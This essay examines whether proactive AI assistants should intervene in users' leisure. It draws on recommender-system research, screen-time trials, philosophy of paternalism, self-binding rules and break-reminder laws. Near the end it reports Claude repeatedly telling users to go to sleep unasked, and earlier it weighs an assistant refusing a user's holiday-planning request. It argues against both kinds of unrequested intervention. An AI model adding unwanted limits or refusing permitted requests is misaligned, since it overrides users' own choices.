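The last user makes porridge in a pan each morning, stirs it while looking out of the window, eats it standing up and then scrubs the pan. They have never mentioned this to the assistant, which has worked it out from the smart hob and the time of their first message each day. The assistant calculates that a microwave would save ten minutes a day, or about sixty hours a year.

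The sixty hours would be saved ten minutes at a time, at seven in the morning, and the saving matters only if the user would rather have those minutes for something else. The assistant knows how long breakfast takes but not what the user gets from it. Stirring the porridge may be the one quiet part of the day. The user would also have to think about breakfast until the new routine became a habit, which according to Rebar typically takes around two months for a daily action.

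The user might not know what they would be giving up by dropping a habit. *Routines Make People Unexpectedly Nostalgic* (Powell, Barasch and Alter, 2024) argues from a series of studies that people don't foresee how nostalgic they will be for ordinary routines. This doesn't mean every habit should be preserved, but it does make it harder to judge what the time spent on one is worth.

The popcorn study gives the best argument for speaking up. People with a strong habit kept eating popcorn they didn't like, so having made porridge this way for years is weak evidence that someone enjoys it. They may have started when they had no microwave and never thought about it again. A friend staying for the weekend might well say, "You know you can do that in two minutes?" without seeming rude.

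But the popcorn argument shows only that the assistant can't tell whether the user likes the routine, not that they would prefer a faster one. If the assistant stays quiet, the user loses at most a little time each morning. A friend also makes the remark once, about one breakfast, whereas an assistant that applied the same reasoning consistently would comment on the order in which the user gets dressed, the mug they wait for and the long way they take round the supermarket, since nearly every habit is inefficient by some measure.

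If a user who spends ten minutes stirring porridge on the hob complains that mornings are a rush, the assistant should mention the microwave, because the user has now said they want a less rushed morning. It should also speak up if the manufacturer recalls the porridge or the user leaves the hob on. Otherwise it can leave the habit alone.

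## What do recommender systems show about optimising free time?

After the guitar, the user in June scrolled through videos until dark, and software probably chose most of them. A recommender system ranks the posts or videos a person could see next and shows them the highest-ranked ones. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief by economists, estimates that more than five billion people use social media, for over two hours a day on average. Proactive assistants have existed for little more than a year, so recommender systems are by far the best evidence of what happens when software optimises leisure.

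### Learning from clicks and minutes

A recommender system records what people click, how long they watch and when they come back, and uses those records to predict how they will react to each new post. It cannot directly measure whether somebody is having a good evening. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

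The method assumes that people engage most with what they most want to see. This is often true, since people tend to finish films they like. But someone can also spend ten minutes on a stranger's post because it makes them angry, and in the data that looks like enthusiasm. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has little financial reason to distinguish the two.

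Milli and colleagues tested the assumption on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked about each tweet without saying which set it came from. People wanted to see the algorithm's choices very slightly more (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they wanted its political tweets less than the political tweets from the recent set (by 0.18), and its tweets overall expressed much more anger (by 0.47). Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, yet it was only marginally better than chronological order at showing them what they said they wanted.

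### A bowl of crisps

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking and the host, meaning well, refills it, although the guest might have preferred the host to take it away. Their mathematical model shows how, even without advertising, a company that only wants to please its users could make the same mistake.

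The model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which considers the session as a whole. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
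- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the person still can't stop until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, so they watch another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost it *W* each. Adding the two stages together gives:

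Items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and won't open it if it expects negative welfare.

If *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, the person wants ten videos and gains half a point from each. The table shows what happens if the company makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

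| *p* | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the person no longer opens the app) | 0 |

Viewing rises by 40 per cent between the first row and the third, while welfare falls by 80 per cent. The company sees steady growth until *p* passes about 0.83, when the person quits.

Longer sessions can also be good for the person. If *p* stayed at 0 and the videos held their real interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.93, they would again watch 14 videos, but their welfare would be 7. The company can't tell from session length alone which of the two has happened.

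Moreishness is not always bad, since a funnier video may be both harder to leave and more worth watching. If *v* rose with *p*, to 1.7 at *p* = 0.5 and 1.82 at *p* = 0.8, welfare would rise from 5 to 6 and then fall to 4.2.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out which kind of content it has. It can survey people about their sessions, or check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer. It can also put a break in the feed and see who leaves. People who are still enjoying themselves will carry on after the break, while people who were only hooked will tend to leave. Autoplay does the opposite of a break by removing a point where people might have reflected and stopped.

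The model measures welfare only by the reflective self's opinion, which is convenient but debatable. Tonietto and colleagues found with their cat video that people enjoy leisure less after reading that it is wasteful. Someone who has absorbed that idea may look back on a pleasant hour of silly videos and call it worthless, and the model would then count it as worthless too.

### Taking the feed away

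In a 2018 experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues tested how a feed affects people by paying a randomly chosen group of American users to leave Facebook for four weeks. These users spent some of the freed time with family and friends and some watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

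*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments run before the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for six weeks felt better than people who left for one, by 0.060 standard deviations on an index that included happiness. The blog Media Confidential (2026) reports that participants, especially those who had left Instagram, mostly spent the time they saved on other apps and websites.

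Blocking more of the phone seems to have a larger effect. For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people who agreed to install an app that cut off their phone's internet for two weeks. They could still call, text and use a laptop. One group started immediately, and the other started two weeks later and served as a comparison until then. In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161.

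Mental health, well-being and attention improved in the first group during those two weeks but did not change in the waiting group. When Castelo and colleagues texted people to ask how they felt, those with the block averaged 6.62 out of 10 and those still waiting averaged 6.02. People with the block also reported spending more time socialising in person, exercising, being outdoors, reading and pursuing hobbies, and less time watching and reading the news.

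The headline claim that the effect on depression was larger than that of antidepressants needs caution. Castelo and colleagues point out that their volunteers differed from clinical patients. They also measured effects against how much people's changes varied, not how much people differed from one another, so their figure of 0.56 can't be compared with Facebook's 0.09. The volunteers knew whether their phones were blocked, and people who volunteer for such a block probably expect it to help. Only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days.

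Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, report a result that sounds larger but comes from a weaker design. They followed 373 young adults and found that symptoms of depression fell by 24.8 per cent and anxiety by 16.1 per cent during a week off social media. The study had no randomly assigned comparison group, and several psychologists told The Star (2025, *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break*) that the design allowed for bias. Participants' total screen time rose slightly during the detox, so much of what they did instead was still on a screen.

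### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The newest of these trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants (84.4 per cent) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so few were giving up an assistant they used mainly for companionship.

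Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Their general mood and the time they spent working didn't change detectably. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still less lonely than the other group, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

When Zhao and colleagues asked people how their social lives had changed, 42.3 per cent of the answers described little or no change, but 7.7 per cent mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI. An assistant can displace goal-free time by being useful, even without an endless feed. Someone who asks a neighbour about tomato blight, rather than ChatGPT, may stay for half an hour and talk about something else.

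The participants knew what they were giving up and had accepted $40 a week to do it, which may have influenced their answers. The effect is also small. Still, it appeared among people who mostly used the assistant for practical help, which is what companies say their assistants are for.

### What small averages mean

Sceptics can argue that most of these numbers give little cause for concern. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) sets out their case. Many trials find that quitting social media has only small short-term effects on mental health, and population-wide links between use and mental health also look small. The sceptics say the effects would be much larger if social media were the main reason teenagers' mental health has worsened since 2012.

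Some trials have found no benefit from limiting social media. Andrea Howard and her students at Carleton University tried to replicate a well-known 2018 experiment in which limiting it had reduced loneliness. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* reports that in all four of their studies, people asked to cut down did no better than those who carried on as normal. Very few cut down much, however, so the studies provide little evidence about people who do. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* pooled randomised trials and did find a benefit, at least for depression.

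Felton replies that the trials don't address the worry about teenagers. They measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks after years of use, while everybody they know stays online. The worry about teenagers is that a whole generation joined at once. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may miss party invitations, and her friends will still have learnt to compare themselves with strangers. Felton concludes that small trial results can't rule out a large effect, but doesn't claim that the effect is large.

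For an assistant, though, the small effects found in the trials are more relevant, because it would be helping one user at a time to use a feed less, which is close to what the trials tested. The average adult would feel a little better at most. The larger effects that Felton has in mind might occur only if most of that user's friends had similar help.

Averages also hide differences between people. In the experiment behind Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's brief, 19 per cent of people thought their smartphone made their life worse, but most thought it made their life better. People can also use something more than they would like and still be glad to have it. The three economists estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, but they also cite estimates that a single platform gives its users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year beyond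 what they pay.

### Limits that people choose

That experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), is also the best evidence on screen-time limits. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some also received a tool for setting their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. The tool was optional, but 89 per cent used it, and the group's time on those apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

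They paid other participants $2.50 for each hour of reduced use. This cut use by 56 minutes a day while the payments continued, and six weeks after they stopped, this group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Using less now makes it easier to use less later, as one would expect of a habit.

The economists estimated from the two results that 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day, came from self-control problems, which habit made worse. The figure was under ten minutes for 22 per cent of people and over a hundred for 13 per cent. These estimates depend on an economic model as well as the experiment, and the data predate the spread of short videos to nearly every platform.

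By contrast, Howard's participants mostly failed to keep to their limits. They began at nearly three hours a day, and the researchers generally told them to keep to 30 minutes. Only 10 per cent managed it for even one week. In the last study, Howard's team raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half of the participants didn't meet the target on any of the 21 days.

The tool probably succeeded where the instruction failed because people chose their own limits, with some guidance, and the app enforced them. An assistant that sends a cheerful daily message about screen time to someone who never asked for it is more like the instruction in Howard's study, and would probably fail too. Modest limits may also last better than strict ones. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which people who used their phones for an hour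 less each day were doing better four months later than people who had given them up for a week.

Limits can vary in strictness. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let some people override a limit immediately, made others wait two, five or twenty minutes, and allowed others no override at all. The idea is that temptation often fades in a few minutes, while a person with a real reason to use the app can still do so after the wait. Apple's and Google's built-in limits mostly allow an immediate override. The best length for the wait is still unknown.

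### Juries and regulators

Courts and regulators have begun to treat engagement features as possible defects. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. Her lawsuit was the first of thousands of similar ones to reach trial. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

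The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the company could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its parent's worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

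In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, it wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and the fine could reach $12 billion. In November the European Commission announced a second case against TikTok, over the "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender system itself, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, welcomes the case but wants binding rules for the whole industry. All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them before any final decision.

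Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out that a feature can increase use either because people love it or because they can't resist it, which is a difficulty in all these cases. The economists would call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, but use it when it is there. That standard would also suit a proactive assistant, even though its messages don't scroll or play automatically. One can ask whether the user, planning in January, would have wanted to receive them on a free Saturday in June.

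### An hour that is already taken

The history of feeds is a good reason to keep assistants away from people's leisure. Companies spent years optimising a measure that was easy to collect, and ended up with products that many people use more than they want to. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time on its site for its own sake, but Kleinberg's party host example shows that good intentions aren't enough if the company still judges success by what people do.

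The same history also weakens the case for silence. If the assistant says nothing on Saturday afternoon, the user still has other software on their phone that isn't designed for restraint. They may spend the afternoon on a feed from a company that has spent years learning how to hold their attention.

This doesn't mean the assistant should compete for the time. The economists estimate that people would still have chosen about 69 per cent of their social media use with perfect self-control. An assistant that interrupted at random moments would therefore be wrong more than two-thirds of the time, and more often with people who have little trouble stopping. About 42 per cent of participants in the experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Interrupting in the third hour of a session would probably be wrong less often than interrupting in the first ten minutes, but the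 assistant would still be guessing.

A better approach is to ask the user beforehand, when no video is playing. The assistant could have asked during the planning in January whether the user was happy with how much they scrolled. If they weren't, it could have offered to switch off autoplay where the app allows it, or to set a limit with a five-minute wait. The user might then play the guitar again, ring a friend or lie there looking at the ceiling.

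Companies may not be keen to build an assistant that helps people close their feeds. Meta makes both Muse and Instagram, so it would lose viewing time if Muse were good at helping people close Instagram. A company without a feed has no such conflict, though it might still prefer that people spend the time with its assistant.

### Would goals be a better measure?

One possible remedy is to optimise for what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tested a version of this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and building a new timeline from the ten that the person most wanted to see. This timeline contained less anger and made people feel happier than Twitter's own selection.

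The new timeline, though, was less hostile mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, along with their attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The pool of tweets was small and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of it, so a larger pool might have produced a better timeline. But even honest answers to "do you want to see this?" didn't capture the value of hearing from the other side, which many people would care about if asked a different question.

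Stated goals have advantages over clicks because the user chose them deliberately and can see and change them. When a person says they want to run a half-marathon, the assistant learns something it could not establish from any number of running videos they watched. If they ask for help reaching that goal, it makes sense to measure their progress towards it.

The same problem arises when the assistant uses that measure to judge the whole afternoon. In Kleinberg's model, *W* stands for the value of everything a person could be doing away from the platform, which a company does not measure if it counts only minutes on its app. An assistant that counts only training runs and Spanish lessons likewise leaves out the stroll and the guitar. If it treats their value as zero, a Spanish lesson will always look like an improvement on them. The assistant could fill a user's week with things they sincerely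 said they wanted and leave them worse off, much as the feed does with things they chose to click on.

The assistant could instead ask the user now and then whether they had spent their free time the way they wanted to. A good stroll would count even though it advanced no goal. But regular ratings would cause the same problem as Etkin's pedometers, since people would start to walk with the score in mind. The assistant also shouldn't simply try to minimise regret. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a platform's users would have no regretted use if they never opened the app. In the same way, a user who never took an afternoon off would have none to regret.

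## Is holding back respectful, or is it paternalism too?

Holding back can be paternalistic, even when it seems to respect the user's choice. Suppose a user has asked for help with a half-marathon. If the assistant doesn't mention the race on a free Saturday because its makers believe that people need more rest, the makers have put their own judgement in place of the user's, for the user's good, in a matter that is the user's to decide. Nagging the user to run may be no worse than this kind of silence.

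Most philosophers who write about paternalism have governments and doctors in mind, and governments can force people to do things. An assistant mostly suggests, refuses or stays silent, so it matters whether any of those can be paternalistic.

### From an unsafe bridge to a maths problem

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force on a competent adult to protect other people, but not for the adult's own good. He allowed a few exceptions. Nobody may sell themselves into slavery, because that would end their freedom to choose, and a bystander may seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no way to warn them.

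In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill. The first is that interference tends to do more harm than good, which supports only a presumption against it. The second is that choosing is valuable in itself. Mill wrote that a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not another way would be better. The difference matters more as assistants improve. An assistant that had read ten years of someone's messages might predict better than they could what would please them, and so overcome the presumption. The second argument would still apply, because the user would not have chosen how to spend their Saturday, even if the assistant arranged it perfectly.

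Mill was writing about coercion. Hausman (2018) points out in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* that Mill had little to say about warnings, which force nobody, so by Mill's standard a friendly text about a long run raises little concern. Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), is wider. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them.

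Seana Shiffrin goes further in a 2000 article that Hausman quotes at length. She thinks the problem lies in the motive. A paternalist takes over a decision that belongs to someone else because she trusts her own judgement more than theirs, and she can do this without using force or even acting. In Hausman's version of one of Shiffrin's examples, Martha refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because she thinks Mary will be better off working it out alone. Mary can still solve the problem or ask somebody else, but Martha has overruled her about what help she needs.

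Shiffrin's account suits assistants best because it covers suggestions, refusals and silence. It also implies that the same silence can be respectful or paternalistic, depending on the reason for it. An assistant is deferring to the user if it doesn't mention the run because the user never asked for reminders, but it is doing what Martha did if it stays quiet because it has concluded that the user works too hard. The user can find out which by asking for a reminder, since a deferential assistant will send it and a paternalistic one will object.

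### When others may step in

Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism allows others to stop someone from harming themselves only when the person isn't really choosing the harm, or for long enough to find out whether they are. In Mill's bridge example, a soft paternalist holds the walker back only until the walker knows about the danger, while a hard paternalist may go on holding him.

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly (2013) doubts that anyone can draw this line clearly. She would grab the arm of a man who was about to drink antifreeze and refused to believe it wasn't a sports drink. She argues that smokers have heard the facts too, but many don't grasp them vividly enough to act on them, so it is unclear whether they count as informed. She would ban cigarettes, and she thinks only weighing benefits against drawbacks can settle how far paternalism should go.

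Conly's argument doesn't extend to an assistant that locks the television until the user has been for a run. She is concerned with grave harms and with laws passed by elected governments, and she specifically doesn't want individuals interfering in each other's lives. Missing a training run is not a grave harm, and Meta is not an elected government.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein prefer nudges, which steer people but leave every option open, such as putting the fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, counts reminders as nudges, so an assistant's text about the long run would be one. He adds that some nudging is inevitable, because every website has a design. This argument defends the cafeteria, which has to put its food somewhere, better than it defends the assistant, which doesn't have to send a text.

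Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but people's judgements conflict. The economist Robert Sugden rejects the idea that behind people's inconsistent choices lies a set of true preferences that an expert could uncover. Hausman, too, thinks it hopeless to base policy on true preferences. He quotes Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who ask whether someone's real valuation of a thing is what they would pay to get it or what they would accept to give it up, and say that no theory can settle the question. The user who wanted to train in January and to wander about town in June has similarly conflicting wishes, and an assistant that treats the January wish as the true one is choosing between them.

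Hausman thinks paternalists in practice rely on rough generalisations, such as that health usually matters more than sweets. These work reasonably well for a whole population but can be wrong about one person. In his example, Mortimer has just lost his job and may really need the chocolate cake. Unlike a cafeteria manager, an assistant might know that Mortimer had lost his job, but it would still have to guess whether he wanted cake, company or to be left alone.

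### Three premises

The case for leaving goal-free time alone can take this form:

1. A stated goal covers only the times and activities the user meant it to cover.
2. Pressing the goal elsewhere puts the assistant's judgement in place of the user's.
3. Doing that needs a strong reason in matters that are the user's own.

If all three are true, an assistant should not push the user about the half-marathon on a Saturday they never meant for training, unless it has a strong reason.

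One objection to the claim about what a goal covers is that people often state goals to hold themselves to them later. The user may have mentioned the race in January because they expected to feel lazy in June, in which case a goal that applied only when they felt like running would be useless to them.

That is a good reason not to let the user's mood decide what a goal covers, but it doesn't refute the premise. Someone who wanted a push on lazy Saturdays meant the goal to cover them. The problem is that most people never say whether they want this. A user who wants pushing and a user who would hate it could both set the goal "Run a half-marathon this year", and the assistant can't tell from the wording which one it has. It can ask when the user sets the goal, which takes a few seconds.

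The claim that pressing a goal replaces the user's judgement is the weakest of the three, because a suggestion leaves the choice open. A single message saying that this week's long run is still to do may remind the user of something they had forgotten, and they can still decide to go back to the guitar. The better objection to such a message is that it interrupts and may make the afternoon feel wasted, not that it is paternalistic.

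The claim is more convincing when the assistant repeats itself or presents an opinion as a fact. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system for inferring people's motivations from their behaviour, warns that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements behind them.

As a remedy, *Behavior Latticing* proposes letting users edit what the system suggests. The wording of a suggestion also matters. "Your long run is still to do" states a fact, whereas "today would be best spent on your long run" ranks the run above everything else the user might prefer. If the user has declined four times, an assistant that sends a fifth message is treating their answer as a mistake.

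One objection to requiring a strong reason for stepping in is that the user may end up better off. Suppose the assistant nags a user all summer to train for a race, and in September the user finishes it and is delighted. That delight counts for something, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The chapter on well-being in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) notes that it may become hard to tell whether an assistant has improved someone's life or the person has merely adapted to the assistant. A user who has heard all summer that free Saturdays are for training may come to judge their Saturdays by that standard.

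The same chapter explains why "better off" is hard to define. Hedonists measure well-being by pleasure, desire theorists by whether people get what they want, and objective-list theorists by goods such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not the person cares about them. An afternoon of bad guitar playing could rate well by the first two standards and poorly by the third. Gabriel and colleagues hold that assistants should not harm their users' well-being, but they take no position on whether assistants should try to improve it. They call how to balance short-term wishes and long-term well-being one of the most important open questions in the field.

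The question was still open two years later. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, asks when an assistant may resist what a user says they want, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. As long as nobody has a good answer, it seems safest to let users decide what flourishing means in their own free time.

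The assistant should also have a stronger reason the harder it pushes. One message needs very little justification, daily messages need more, and blocking an app needs a great deal. So the assistant could still send a single well-timed reminder about the race, but it shouldn't nag the user all summer without being asked.

### Every hour of the holiday

Suppose a user has ten days in Portugal and asks the assistant to plan every waking hour. The assistant has evidence that schedules can make leisure feel like work. Should it refuse, or explain the value of an empty afternoon?

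Refusing would be paternalistic, as Martha was. The holiday is the user's own business, the user has said what they want, and the assistant would be withholding it because it trusted its own view of holidays over the user's. Hausman observes that Martha's refusal also saves her trouble, and a friend might decline to plan ten days in Portugal because it sounds exhausting, but an assistant can't easily give that reason.

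Refusing is more disrespectful than an unwanted reminder about the run, because it goes against something the user said outright, while the reminder is based on a guess about something they never mentioned. The assistant would also have little evidence for refusing, since Tonietto and Malkoc warned against applying their scheduling results to multi-day holidays.

The user may have good reasons for wanting a full timetable. They might be travelling with children who fight when they have nothing to do, have saved for the trip for years, or be sick of making decisions. Handing over every hour of the holiday is itself a choice, and Sunstein argues that respecting people's preference not to choose is the opposite of paternalism.

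A lecture is less bad than a refusal because the user at least gets the plan, but it still implies that they haven't thought about their own holiday. The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026) calls withholding help on the assumption that a person can't handle it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". It tells the model to make clear any risks the person may have missed and then respect their choice. On that approach, the assistant should mention that the ferry arrives after the museum closes. It might add, in one sentence, that it can leave an afternoon open if they like, and it should then plan the afternoon.

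Handing the question back would not be much better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can weaken people's control over their own lives, lists responses that protect a user's autonomy, such as asking what matters most to them or saying that the decision is theirs. These are good responses to someone who wants the assistant to decide whether they should leave their job, but someone who asks for a timetable and gets "What feels right to you?" has good reason to be annoyed.

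### Starting and complying

The holiday and the free Saturday suggest a simple rule that restraint should limit what an assistant starts, but not what it does on request. The rule is appealing because a request is direct evidence of what the user wants, and answering it interrupts nobody. An assistant that followed the rule would not bring up the guitar in June, but would write a practice schedule if the user asked for one.

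The rule should depend on whether the user asked for that kind of help, not on who spoke first. If the user says in January, "Remind me every Saturday," a reminder in June is something they requested, even though the assistant sends it unprompted. But if they ask whether it will rain and the assistant replies that it's a perfect day for the long run, the assistant brought up the run, even though the user began the conversation.

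A user's request for help should cover only the messages they could reasonably have expected when they made it. Someone who asks for help with a half-marathon can expect a training plan, and probably a question if they miss several runs, but they wouldn't expect the assistant to comment on a walk into town. Without this limit, a company could claim that a user who taps "help me reach my goals" while setting up an app has asked for every message the assistant will ever send.

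Another objection is that some requests are bad for the person making them. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), on how language models respond to vulnerable people, describes a dilemma in which overriding what users say they want erodes their trust, but complying uncritically abandons a duty of care. A middle option is to warn people and then help them. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) recommends this for systems that handle brain data, which could warn users about a risky request or suggest a less invasive option instead of blocking it. An assistant could do the same for someone who asks for a training plan with no rest days. It should refuse only when the likely harm is serious, much more so than a tiring holiday.

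The rule also can't ban an assistant from ever speaking first. The walker whose towpath has closed would want to know, even though they never asked. Feinberg's soft paternalist would tell them, then let them walk wherever they liked.

### Tied to the mast

Sometimes a user asks the assistant to hold them to a plan later, even if they have changed their mind by then. This is a self-binding request. The classic example is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

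There is some evidence that reminding people of their own limits helps. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment by Stewart and Wohl in which 59 students set themselves a spending limit and then played a simulated slot machine. About 90 per cent of those who saw a pop-up reminder kept to the limit, compared with 43 per cent of those who didn't. The difference is large, but the sample was small and the students were playing in a laboratory. The pop-up also only reminded people, so we can learn little from it about software that keeps pressing them.

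Dworkin's definition requires a lack of consent, so an assistant that holds users to a plan they agreed to isn't obviously paternalistic. But by June the user may no longer consent. Treating the January choice as what the user really wants, on the grounds that they were calmer then, relies on the idea of true preferences, which Sugden rejects. The user also knew less in January, when they hadn't tried the training and didn't know about the knee.

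It makes more sense to treat a self-binding request as an agreement with terms for cancelling it. Odysseus's crew were right to ignore him because he had predicted the exact plea he would make and had explained why it shouldn't count, and because the danger would soon be behind them. Few requests to an assistant are so clear. The following rules would let an assistant honour the clear ones without trapping anybody:

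1. A goal alone binds no one. If the user has only said that they want to run a half-marathon, "leave me alone" takes effect immediately.
2. The assistant holds out only if the user asked it to ignore later objections, and said what it should do and until when.
3. It never pushes harder than the user agreed to. Permission to send a second reminder is not permission to lock the television.
4. New facts release the user. An injury, a bereavement or an unexpected guest is something the earlier self didn't plan for, and the assistant should take the user's word for it.
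5. The user can always cancel the whole arrangement, without giving a reason, after a short wait that they agreed to in advance.

The wait in the last rule serves the same purpose as holding the walker at the bridge. It gives the user time to find out whether they have changed their mind or are only tempted. If they still want out after twenty minutes, or the next morning for a larger commitment, the assistant follows the later wish. People can lie about a guest to get around the fourth rule, but an assistant that demanded proof would be worse than the occasional lie.

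These rules settle the case of the user who wanted to stop drinking on weekdays but one Wednesday asks the assistant to put wine back on the shopping list. If the user had only asked for help, the assistant can mention the plan once and then add the wine. If the user had said, "Don't order it on a weekday, even if I tell you to," it can hold off for the agreed time. If the user replies that friends are coming to dinner, it should order the wine.

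### "Is this a good time for a break?"

Companies and lawmakers have begun making assistants interrupt people for their own good. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. In the pop-up shown in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI tells the user they have been chatting a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. The user can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI presented the reminders as a way to keep users in control of their time, but gave no figures on whether people who saw one took a break.

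This is extremely mild paternalism, because the user can dismiss the message in a second. But they didn't ask for it, and neither button lets them say they don't want another.

California went further for children. In October 2025, the governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Mill would have found this easier to accept, since he presumed against paternalism only for adults.

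New York's rule also covers adults, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out, but doesn't mention breaks. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. It requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that.

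Telling people a fact usually respects their judgement. But most people who use a companion chatbot already know that it isn't human, so the New York notice reminding them of this has another purpose. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state lawmaker Alex Bores says the reminder interrupts a process in which some people become emotionally attached. That makes it a nudge about what an adult should grow fond of.

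Reminding people that they're talking to a chatbot may not work, either. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They point to studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots while knowing what they were. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. They argue that the reminder could deepen the loneliness that led an isolated person to the chatbot. They haven't tested this, and they call for research on when to show such reminders and when to pause them.

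Claude has been telling people to go to bed, apparently without anyone planning it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of Reddit users had reported this over several months. Claude told one of them to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another complained that it often did this at about 8:30 in the morning. Some users found the messages thoughtful and others annoying. An Anthropic employee called the habit a "bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. Outside experts suggested causes ranging from phrases in the training data to hidden instructions, but nobody has established the cause.

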